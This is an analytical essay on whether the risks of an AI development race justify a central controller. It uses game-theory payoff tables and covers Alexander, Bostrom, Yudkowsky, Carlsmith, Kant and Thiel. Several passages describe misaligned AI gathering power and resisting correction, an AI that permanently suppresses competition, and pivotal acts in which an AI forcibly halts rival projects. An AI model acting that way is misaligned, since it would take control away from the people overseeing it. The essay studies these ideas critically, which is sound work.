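# Does the fear of AI competition justify centralized control of AI?

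## Why does blaming competition for AI's dangers point towards central control?

A few organizations, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and some already plan for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. Several of their leaders say that humans could lose control of the technology. They say they keep developing it largely because their rivals do.

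Many writers on AI risk accept that account and trace the danger to competition itself. They argue that developers who would all prefer to be careful hurry because the others do. This suggests giving a single authority the power to stop the race. Critics fear that such an authority could do more harm than the race it ended. The reasoning that leads from rivalry to a single authority is easiest to see in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

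### Two developers and a testing schedule

Suppose two frontier developers, Alpha and Beta, each have a new model nearly ready. Each can test its model carefully for six months or rush it out after one month. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting everything the company cares about, including safety.

| | Beta tests carefully | Beta rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests carefully** | Alpha 3, Beta 3 | Alpha 0, Beta 4 |
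| **Alpha rushes** | Alpha 4, Beta 0 | Alpha 1, Beta 1 |

If Beta tests carefully, Alpha gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing, because rushing brings it the customers and investors five months early. If Beta rushes, Alpha gets 0 by testing and 1 by rushing. So rushing leaves Alpha one point better off whatever Beta does; game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Beta faces the same payoffs, so both rush, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had tested.

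This can happen even if neither company is greedy or ignorant. The payoffs already include the risk of a badly tested model. Talking beforehand doesn't help either, since Alpha's best reply is to rush even if it believes Beta's promise to test.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed this game, the prisoner's dilemma, at the RAND research institute in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) calls the wider family of such cases multipolar traps, in which competitors give up something they value for an edge over the others.

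A multipolar trap is a situation in which competitors, whether two or twenty, each act sensibly for themselves but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one AI company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others match the cut to keep up, and all of them spend less on safety than they would like while holding roughly the same place in the race.

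Only the ranking of the figures in the table matters, not their exact values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give each side 2 instead of 1 when both race, and racing is still the dominant strategy. Their table represents a view they reject, that powerful states serve their own interest by racing to AGI.

Staff at the real companies talk as if their employers were in this game. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A statement by senior staff that month acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. But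 these staff have an interest in saying so, because a company that cannot slow down alone has an excuse for not slowing down.

There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a private risk capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The data did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels. The paper instead attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. That fits the trap, and it suggests that warning people of the danger may do little for players who are behind. But the participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a serious AI accident would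 harm everybody.

Other evidence counts against reading the table literally. In the table nobody holds back alone, yet in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company's smaller-scale research continued. Perhaps a six-month delay would have hurt the company much more. Even so, the pressure leaves a company some room to act on its own.

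### The inference

The argument for central control takes the trap as its starting point and runs as follows.

1. Rivalry makes every developer cut corners on safety, including those who would rather not.
2. With AI the result could be irreversible.
3. Only a body above the rivals can stop them.
4. So such a body should exist.

Step 1 restates the table in words. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they report a serious counterargument that researchers may learn how to make powerful AI safe mainly by studying it and using it as a research assistant. If so, a slowdown would also slow safety work, and hurrying would reduce safety less than the table implies.

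Step 2 sets AI apart from other industries where rivals cut corners. After a bad accident, an ordinary industry usually gets stricter rules and carries on. That requires people who can still write the rules, and with AI they might lose control to the machines themselves. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Power and resources are useful for nearly any aim, so a capable enough misaligned system might gather them and resist correction, and nobody could then switch it off and try again.

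People might lose control to other people as well as to AI. Whoever gained a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, could refuse ever to give it up. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research, would make both outcomes more worrying because it would leave very little time to notice a mistake. All of this is conjecture about systems that do not exist yet, but the argument needs only a real chance that it happens, and a race would raise that chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably shorten the time available for alignment, the work of making AI act as intended, and could push officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

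Step 3 is the disputed one. It is appealing because neither company can escape the situation in the table by changing its own behaviour, and neither can trust the other's word, so it seems that someone with power over both must step in. Here, a "central controller" means any single body, public or private, that can decide who builds advanced AI and how. A government could be the central controller for the companies on its territory.

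But governments are rivals too. The US Treasury's line in September 2026 was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A controller in Washington would free American companies from their trap but leave the United States in the same trap with China. If we apply step 3 again, the controller has to stand above states. The reasoning ultimately leads to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Under the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

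Centralization means merging many AI developers, or authority over them, into one. In the strict sense, it means that only one project trains frontier models. Central control does not require this, because a regulator that builds no AI itself could hold a veto over ten competing companies.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3. Even if only a body above the rivals can stop them, it should exist only if it would do less damage than the race, and the table has no evidence on that. Under such a body, the world would give up pluralism, the existence of many independent centres of power that can refuse, criticize and replace one another. The worst possible result is value lock-in, in which one set of values or one regime is fixed for so long that later generations cannot change it. Both the race and central control could end in something irreversible, so step 2 counts against both.

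### Changing the payoffs and ruling the players

Step 3 also conflates two claims. The table supports the claim that someone or something must change the payoffs, but not the claim that one body must rule.

A penalty on rushing changes the payoffs in the table. With a penalty of 2, a company that rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4, and if both rush, each gets minus 1. A company that tests still gets 3 if its rival tests and 0 if its rival rushes, so testing is now the better choice either way. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because rushing gained a company only 1 in either case. If both companies expect the penalty, neither rushes and it is never imposed. A court could impose it through damages, an insurer through premiums, or a regulator through fines, and rivals who expect to meet again can punish each other, all without deciding who may build AI.

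The payoffs may also be different from the start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the loser, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing against a careful rival then has no advantage over being careful too, and racing is no longer the dominant choice.

Abraham and colleagues make the point more generally. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. Suppose getting there first is worth 10 and second 2, and a country on the baseline path still comes first one time in four against a country that accelerates. If both take the baseline path, each can expect 6. If only one accelerates, it can expect 8 and its rival 4. If both accelerate, each can again expect 6. Whenever either country accelerates, both payoffs are then reduced by the same amount to account for the added danger.

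If the shared cost is 1, a country that rushes alone gets 7, more than the 6 it would get if both were careful. A country facing a rusher gets 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 3, rushing alone gets only 5, and a country with a careful rival does best to be careful too. The incentive to rush against a careful rival disappears when the cost reaches 2. In the paper's notation, this happens when *c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *c* is the shared cost, *x* is a careful country's chance of coming first against a rusher, and *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second.

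*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* develops the same idea from the probability of catastrophe, *p*. If a mutual pause is worth 0, a successful win is worth *W* and a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, then building alone has a positive expected value only when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means *p* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore not want to build alone if *p* is above 10 per cent. If they think it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more.

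If these models are right, mutual care can hold without an enforcer, because neither side gains by breaking it. That removes much of the case for step 3, though I think not all of it, because mutual rushing is stable too. In the example with a cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to rush gets 3 by rushing and only 1 by holding back. Each side therefore needs assurance about the other, which requires verification, meaning ways for the parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. An inspector can provide this without governing the parties.

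Both sides also have to see the danger in the same way. If one side thinks the danger is low, its payoffs are still those of the old game, so it will rush, and then the other will too. The payoffs that count are those of the people who decide. One reader of the essay objected that, for an individual, superintelligence built soon might mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A company head who believed this might put *W* very high.

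Defenders of step 3 can also reply that the power to change payoffs tends to grow. Deterring a company that expects to build AGI takes an enormous penalty, and whoever can impose it and inspect every data centre for violations already has a good deal of control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay sympathetic to restraint, concedes that many versions of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralize AI development.

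On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for federal law to require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government stop a company from training a model or putting one on the market. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The audits and the pause would change the payoffs but leave the companies competing. With the authority to block training, the government would come close to meeting the definition of a central controller, at least for American developers.

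In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, in which a few people can impose their will on the rest without effective checks. They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, argued that Amodei's rules would reduce competition, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the many makers of small custom models cannot.

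## Who has argued for a central controller, and what exactly did they say?

The veto Amodei suggested would bind only developers within reach of American law. Scott Alexander, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already taken the argument for central control much further, and further than most recent proposals for a single national AI project or an international ban. Critics often quote their most alarming lines, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that Alexander, and often Yudkowsky, would risk a Stalin to escape competition. But all three also stated reservations.

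### Alexander's Gardener

Alexander, a blogger, uses the name Moloch for the incentives behind multipolar traps. Nobody chose these incentives, and hardly anybody likes them. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and it originally belonged to an ancient god of child sacrifice.

He gives four reasons why these traps haven't already made life much worse: there are spare resources, there are physical limits on how hard anyone can push, companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its workers tolerably while it needs them, but that pressure disappears once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply.

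That leaves coordination, which for Alexander means agreements plus some way to enforce them. Governments provide it, but so do guilds, schools, religions and students who shun cheaters. He thinks all of these fall into traps too, because their members compete for jobs and status.

Here he discusses monarchy. He calls a monarch "an unincentivized incentivizer", someone who has already won every competition and can therefore act from outside them all, and he thinks people malign the argument unfairly. But he immediately adds that such a country follows "the whim of one guy", and gives the emperor Caligula as his example. He writes that with perfect coordination from above "you risk Stalin", and that without any central authority you are stuck in every trap. At this point he doesn't choose between the two, and calls it "a really hard problem".

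Later in the essay, Alexander considers a proposal by another blogger, Warg Franklin, for a traditional authoritarian society that would shut out destructive competition. He admires the diagnosis but thinks the plan would fail, because foreign armies, companies and ideas would keep putting pressure on the society until it joined the race, lost it, or spent more and more on defence. He objects that the authority would be too small, and concludes that only "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values" would be enough.

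The Gardener is a superintelligence. Alexander relies on the idea, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that an intelligence explosion could put one machine so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition. He says he isn't seeking the job himself and wants it to go to humans or to something that respects them. He also accepts that the superintelligence we get might not be on our side. He doesn't explain who would build the Gardener or how anyone would check its values beforehand. Nor could anyone correct it afterwards, since he says elsewhere in the essay that a superintelligence would hold most of the power and that trying to coordinate with it would be useless.

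### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's singleton is a more neutral idea. The agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom describes several mild forms. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine could rule almost unnoticed, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. There might even be no ruler, if everyone came to share the same basic values. In an early mailing-list post, Bostrom wrote that his hypothesis did not specify what a singleton would aim at, and that it could aim to let people pursue their own goals without coercion.

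He claims a singleton could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. He also thinks creating one in advance could keep a single state, elite or individual from using a decisive strategic advantage to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources.

In the same paper, Bostrom gives a short version of the critics' case. When a state goes bad today, its rivals may overtake it or invade, some of its people may leave, and better-run countries can inspire reform or revolution. None of this would work against a bad singleton, because there would be nobody outside it. "All the eggs are in one basket," he writes, adding that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. He thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, but he doesn't say whether we should want one, only that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

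### The urn of inventions

Bostrom made a more developed argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We haven't drawn a black ball yet, but we can't put a ball back once it is out.

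Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would make the same discovery. A ban on the materials would come too late to save many cities. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he attributes this to luck.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

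- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

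Besides easily made bombs, Bostrom describes another kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something terribly destructive. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if whichever struck first could escape retaliation. In a note, he says that a race to superintelligence could be a further example.

He sees four possible ways out. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing especially dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing human motives enough to remove the danger looks infeasible to him. The other two are preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they strongly resist.

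### The surveillance scheme

Bostrom calls his picture of such policing the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

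He writes that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He thinks the scheme might save money at that price, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes.

This scheme is meant for dangers like the easy bomb, where almost anyone could be the threat. For dangerous incentives between powerful actors, Bostrom's remedy is global governance, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as well make conflict between states worse. So people who want a central controller to stop an AI race don't have to defend the neck tags, unless AI becomes so easy to misuse that a handful of people could cause a catastrophe with it.

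Futurism reported that Bostrom "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance", but his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. He explains that he says little about the downsides because they are well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. He does note that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, he adds, it could be "game over for political progress". *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, reports his position more accurately than the magazine did, saying he thinks we should consider such surveillance to the extent that the hypothesis is true. The essay questions the premises, partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

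Still, Bostrom leans further towards control than that disclaimer suggests. He argues that a black ball might give only days or hours of warning, too little time to build a control system, so he discusses building one in advance and leaving it on standby. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on, but he says the risk might be worth accepting. He suggests that the system should run only with the permission of several independent parties. He adds that a careful project in calm times might even reduce the danger of totalitarianism, if it prevented a worse project begun in a crisis.

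He also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory do the governing if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. The means needn't all be legitimate. His immediate advice is much milder and includes background checks in some biological laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

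Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* credits him with defining "pivotal act" and says the term spread when MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021. The discussion forum LessWrong defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but according to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

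LessWrong's page explains the idea with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. The dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops the game. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term narrow because researchers can otherwise describe almost any useful work as saving the world.

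One example on the page involves no coercion. An AI with only a few abilities scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so they do a century of work in less than four days. The copies could then work on the alignment problem without hurrying, while everyone else carried on as before.

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky thinks the only way to save humanity is for someone to use AI to prevent everybody else from building AI that destroys the world. The example critics remember is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train their models. Yudkowsky says he doesn't actually advocate this and calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level of what you'd have to do". In the version on the wiki page *Pivotal act*, tiny self-replicating machines melt the GPUs and do nothing else. This restriction fits his aim of finding a single task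 such that an AI limited to it would be much safer to build than one that could do anything.

Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many readers take "pivotal act" to mean using AGI to conquer the world. That reading has some basis. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* reports that its author knows a number of people who argue, some jokingly and some seriously, that one "aligned" team should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. The same author's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes reaching the same safety through many acts by many people and institutions. That would take more coordination but, the follow-up argues, less extreme risk-taking.

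### What each controller would need

| | What it must be able to do | Who it would be | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alexander's Gardener** | Suppress all competition and promote human values | A superintelligence that shares those values | Permanently |
| **Bostrom's singleton** | Defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain | Anything from a democratic world republic to a machine | Possibly for ever |
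| **Bostrom's two remedies** | Intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and make states cooperate when the stakes are highest | States for the policing; a world institution or a dominant superpower for the governance | Until protective technology removes the danger, which may never happen |
| **Yudkowsky's pivotal act** | Stop others from building catastrophic AI, or greatly improve the odds in some other way | Whoever first has an AI that can do it | The act may be short, but its effect must last |

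The pivotal act of burning every GPU once would only delay the race, because people can make chips again. Whoever did it would have to solve the alignment problem during the delay or stay on to stop the rebuilding, and in the second case would become a central controller. So the pivotal act may require lasting control, even though it looks the most limited of the four because it ends. The fifty researchers avoid this difficulty because they produce knowledge.

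### Do these texts license tyranny?

None of the three writers recommends absolute power for a human ruler. A less well-known writer comes close in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, which argues that the fewer individuals control AGI at first, the better. The author expects that most people now in power would produce very good results if their rule were absolutely secure, because they would have nothing to fear. The author acknowledges that the psychological evidence for this is indirect.

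The charge is weak against Bostrom's singleton paper, which describes the danger of a bad singleton as clearly as his critics do. It is stronger against *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. That paper makes no overall recommendation, but it says that a risk of totalitarianism might be worth taking and that the stabilizing power need not act legitimately. Both remarks depend on the existence of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and there may be no such technology. A government that quoted Bostrom to justify surveillance today would have to omit that condition.

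Yudkowsky explicitly declined to advocate burning the GPUs. The problem is his definition of a pivotal act, which judges an act entirely by its distant result. It doesn't require anyone's consent or limit what the actor may do with the same AI afterward. It would be unfair to call the definition a plan for tyranny, but someone with such a plan could sincerely call it a pivotal act.

The charge fits Alexander best. He wants a power that nobody could remove, and he describes a gardener as someone who removes whatever does not conform to the pattern. He argues that refusing a Gardener wouldn't leave people free, because a hostile superintelligence or endless competition would destroy what they value anyway. That argument works only if those are the alternatives. If a world of many powers can be kept tolerably safe, we still face the choice between Stalin and the trap, which he called a really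 hard problem and did not claim to have solved.

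## What is the objection, and does it hold?

The usual objection to Alexander's Gardener, and to milder forms of central control, is that the cure for competition would be worse than the disease. People who say this may mean any of four things:

- Comparative: a central controller would bring a disaster that is worse, or more likely, than the one it prevents.
- Epistemic: nobody knows the right values well enough to have the last word.
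- Ratchet: a controller that gets emergency powers will keep them when the emergency is over.
- Motive: the people who warn about competition would gain from ending it.

All four can be true at once, but they rest on different evidence, and a good answer to one may do nothing against another.

### Comparing the disasters

The philosopher Immanuel Kant made the comparison about states in 1795, in *Perpetual Peace*, an essay on how war might end for good. He agreed that independent neighbouring states are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, unless a federation prevents the fighting. He also thought every ruler would like to bring lasting peace by ruling the whole world.

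Kant rejected merging states under one superior power in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*. Separate states are "rationally preferable", he wrote, because a merger would end in a universal monarchy, and laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He expected the result to be a "soulless despotism" that stifles "the seeds of the good" and then falls into anarchy, the disorder the merger was meant to prevent.

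Kant agreed that rivalry without a common authority is dangerous, but he rejected a single central power as the solution. However dangerous central control may be, Alpha and Beta still have the same reasons to rush, so it is a mistake to use the objection to dismiss the problem, as people often do.

Kant's hopes for peace without a monarch have not been borne out. He thought that the spirit of commerce was incompatible with war and would sooner or later take hold in every state. The investor Peter Thiel, who also fears a world state, gave a counterexample in an interview recorded by Stanford's Hoover Institution in October 2024. Norman Angell's 1910 bestseller *The Great Illusion* argued that trade and finance had tied countries together so closely that a world war would destroy more than it created, but the First World War broke out four years later.

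Kant was also writing when no war could destroy civilization. Thiel observed in the same interview that a promise of peace and safety helps a ruler far more today than it would have in 1750, because the alternative may be the destruction of everything. AI might also remove the weakness that Kant expected to bring down a universal monarchy. If machines can enforce laws equally well at any distance, the despotism need not collapse, which would make it worse than the one he described. Both dangers he compared, war and universal despotism, have grown since 1795, so his verdict doesn't settle the present case.

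Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a central controller would cut this to 4 per cent but bring an 8 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship. Assume that at most one of these happens, and that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a dictatorship as a loss of *d*. The expected loss is then 0.10 with the race and 0.04 + 0.08*d* with the controller. The controller is the worse choice when 0.08*d* is more than 0.06, or when dictatorship is more than 75 per cent as bad as catastrophe.

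This assumes that competition never ends in dictatorship, though the winner of a race might well become a dictator. If competition carried a 3 per cent chance of dictatorship, its expected loss would be 0.10 + 0.03*d*, and the controller would be the worse choice only if dictatorship were more than 1.2 times as bad as catastrophe. If the two were equally bad, the controller would be the better choice, with a 12 per cent total chance of disaster compared with 13 per cent under competition.

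In general, the break-even value of *d* is the controller's reduction in the chance of catastrophe divided by its increase in the chance of dictatorship. Small changes in the assumptions move it a long way:

| Illustrative case | Chance of catastrophe: race, controller | Chance of dictatorship: race, controller | Controller is worse if dictatorship is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the controller risks dictatorship | 10%, 4% | 0%, 8% | 75% as bad as catastrophe |
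| The race risks it too | 10%, 4% | 3%, 8% | 120% as bad |
| The race risks it too, and the controller prevents less | 10%, 7% | 3%, 8% | 60% as bad |
| The race risks it too, and the controller is easier to remove | 10%, 4% | 3%, 5% | 300% as bad |

How bad dictatorship is by comparison depends partly on what "catastrophe" means. If it means the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's minimum for the devastation of civilization, the survivors could rebuild, and a permanent dictatorship could easily be worse. If it means extinction, many people would prefer almost any regime under which their descendants survived. But *d* could still exceed 1, because a regime could be cruel enough to make extinction preferable.

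The calculation also counts no harm from a controller that never becomes a dictatorship. Critics can fairly object that everyone else would still depend on the goodwill of even a benevolent controller, and that someone with a kind master is still a slave. Suppose this dependence is only 2 per cent as bad as catastrophe, and that it occurs in the 88 per cent of cases in which the controller brings neither dictatorship nor catastrophe. That adds nearly 0.02 to the controller's expected loss. If the race has a 3 per cent chance of ending in dictatorship, the break-even value falls from 120 to about 85 per cent, and the controller becomes the worse option when dictatorship and catastrophe are equally bad.

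The comparative version is a sound form of argument, but its conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has. When both disasters are equally bad, the controller's advantage of 12 against 13 disappears if its chance of dictatorship is 10 per cent instead of 8, and nobody can estimate these probabilities to within two percentage points. It is therefore overconfident to say either that centralized control is certainly worse than the danger of AI or that the danger obviously justifies it.

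### The last word on values

A controller could avoid all cruelty and still be wrong about what people should want. Carlsmith lists ordinary cases in which people tried to control something and learned to leave it alone: fixing a partner, planning an economy, designing the perfect city, adjusting an ecosystem. People usually fail at these because they lack the knowledge or power.

Believers in superintelligence reply that a sufficiently advanced machine would be neither ignorant nor weak, and Carlsmith reports hearing talk that the planned economy might therefore work after all. He thinks this way of thinking also weakens another reason for modesty, that somebody else might use the power better. Normally a person might admit that Abraham Lincoln was wiser and should be president instead. But if AI could make them both as wise and expert as possible, they would differ only in what they cared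 about, and most people trust their own values over a stranger's. So people who expect superintelligence have less reason to yield to anyone else just when the power at stake is greatest.

People fear a misaligned AI because it would want to rule the universe and use everything in it for its own purposes. In the picture Carlsmith attributes to Yudkowsky, in deliberately simplified form, any sufficiently capable agent will want something like that by default, and the AI's only fault is that it has the wrong values. Carlsmith's awkward point is that a person who installed their own values over the universe would be doing the same thing with values they happened to like. Everyone else would have to trust that those values were good and that they would last. The second would be hard to trust because the ruler would no longer need anyone's goodwill, and that need does a lot to keep ordinary people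 decent.

Independent powers can correct one another. If each of ten powers has a 20 per cent chance of settling on seriously bad values, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten go wrong is about one in ten million, so at least one will almost certainly be left to set a better example. A single controller has the same 20 per cent chance of going wrong, but there is no outside power to show it the mistake.

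Suppose instead that the 20 per cent is each power's chance of building an AI that kills everybody. With ten powers, the chance that at least one does so is 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a lone controller. Real powers copy each other's mistakes, so both results for the ten powers are exaggerated. Still, having many powers helps when one good example can correct the rest, and hurts when one failure is enough to ruin everyone.

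This makes the epistemic version very strong against Alexander's Gardener but much weaker against a body that only stops people from training certain dangerous systems. To support such a body, we only need to agree that mass death is bad, which hardly anyone disputes. But an authority that decided which AI models were safe might soon be deciding what a model may tell its users about religion or politics, and then the objection would apply to it too.

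The Gardener has two defenses. First, Carlsmith allows that some of our suspicion of power may simply be dislike of power in other people's hands, an idea he takes from Nietzsche. Second, competition also selects values, as Alexander argues, so leaving the world to many rivals doesn't guarantee that the question of values stays open. But Carlsmith thinks that how badly goodness does in competition is an empirical question, and he suspects that goodness has some strength of its own. The second defense therefore needs evidence that nobody has yet produced, and the Gardener would end the search for it.

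### Emergency powers

Thiel's argument is about how a controller might gain power. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance and data-analysis company Palantir, gave four lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 about the Antichrist, the tyrant whose rise marks the beginning of the end of the world in Christian prophecy. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which draws on recordings, he said that "the Antichrist will come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop."

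Thiel had explained the reasoning in the Hoover interview the year before. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in a story of 1900, and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in a novel a few years later, imagined an Antichrist who takes over the whole world. Thiel thinks both stories have a plot hole, because the Antichrist wins power by giving speeches so hypnotic that nobody can remember a word of them. He says a more believable mechanism has existed since 1945. Nobody would want a worldwide surveillance state for its own sake, but people who were frightened enough of nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI might accept one.

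Part of Thiel's argument concerns wording. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb offered the choice "one world or none", which Thiel says is really the same question as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" Anyone who wants to survive has to choose one world under the first wording, but the second makes both options sound bad, so people start looking for a third. This is a fair criticism of the claim that only a body above the rivals can stop them, since a penalty or an inspection agreement could also change their behaviour.

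Thiel then says that people should worry about both dangers but much more about world government, because almost nobody worries about it. That doesn't follow. Extra attention might do more good when few people worry about a danger, but their indifference doesn't make the danger larger or more likely.

His example of 1946 also counts against him, because it shows that fear alone is not enough to bring about a world state. Fear of nuclear war was intense and well founded, and prominent people called for one world. The United Nations already existed, but it did not become a world government. The interviewer, Peter Robinson, called it a kind of world parliament that "didn't work".

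The ratchet version of the objection is about whether governments keep the power they gain in an emergency. Thiel's best evidence for it is financial. Reason reports that he blamed the Patriot Act, the US Treasury's administrative apparatus and the centralization of international payments through the SWIFT messaging network for making it "quite difficult to hide one's money". The United States passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, so he was describing the effects of an emergency law 24 years later. Reason's writer links his warning to *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the economic historian Robert Higgs, although Thiel did not mention it. One such law is some evidence of a ratchet, but it is very far from a world tyranny, and the United States still changed its government at elections.

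AI makes the ratchet more worrying. A wartime power has a natural end when the war is over, but the power to stop people from building dangerous AI would have to last for as long as anyone could make the chips and remember the methods, unless some protective technology removed the danger. The controller could therefore keep its powers without breaking a promise. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would help only while they were free to refuse.

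Thiel is not consistent about emergencies. Reason magazine quotes him praising an anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". He warns against this reasoning, but here he applies it to a danger he takes seriously.

Thiel's remedy also has the problem he sees in other people's. He hopes for a *katechon*, the biblical term for a force that holds back the Antichrist, and his main candidate is the United States. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes his concession that anything too weak to become the Antichrist "probably isn't that good as a katechon". He therefore calls America the natural candidate for both roles. Outside theology too, a state or company strong enough to prevent a world controller may be strong enough to become one.

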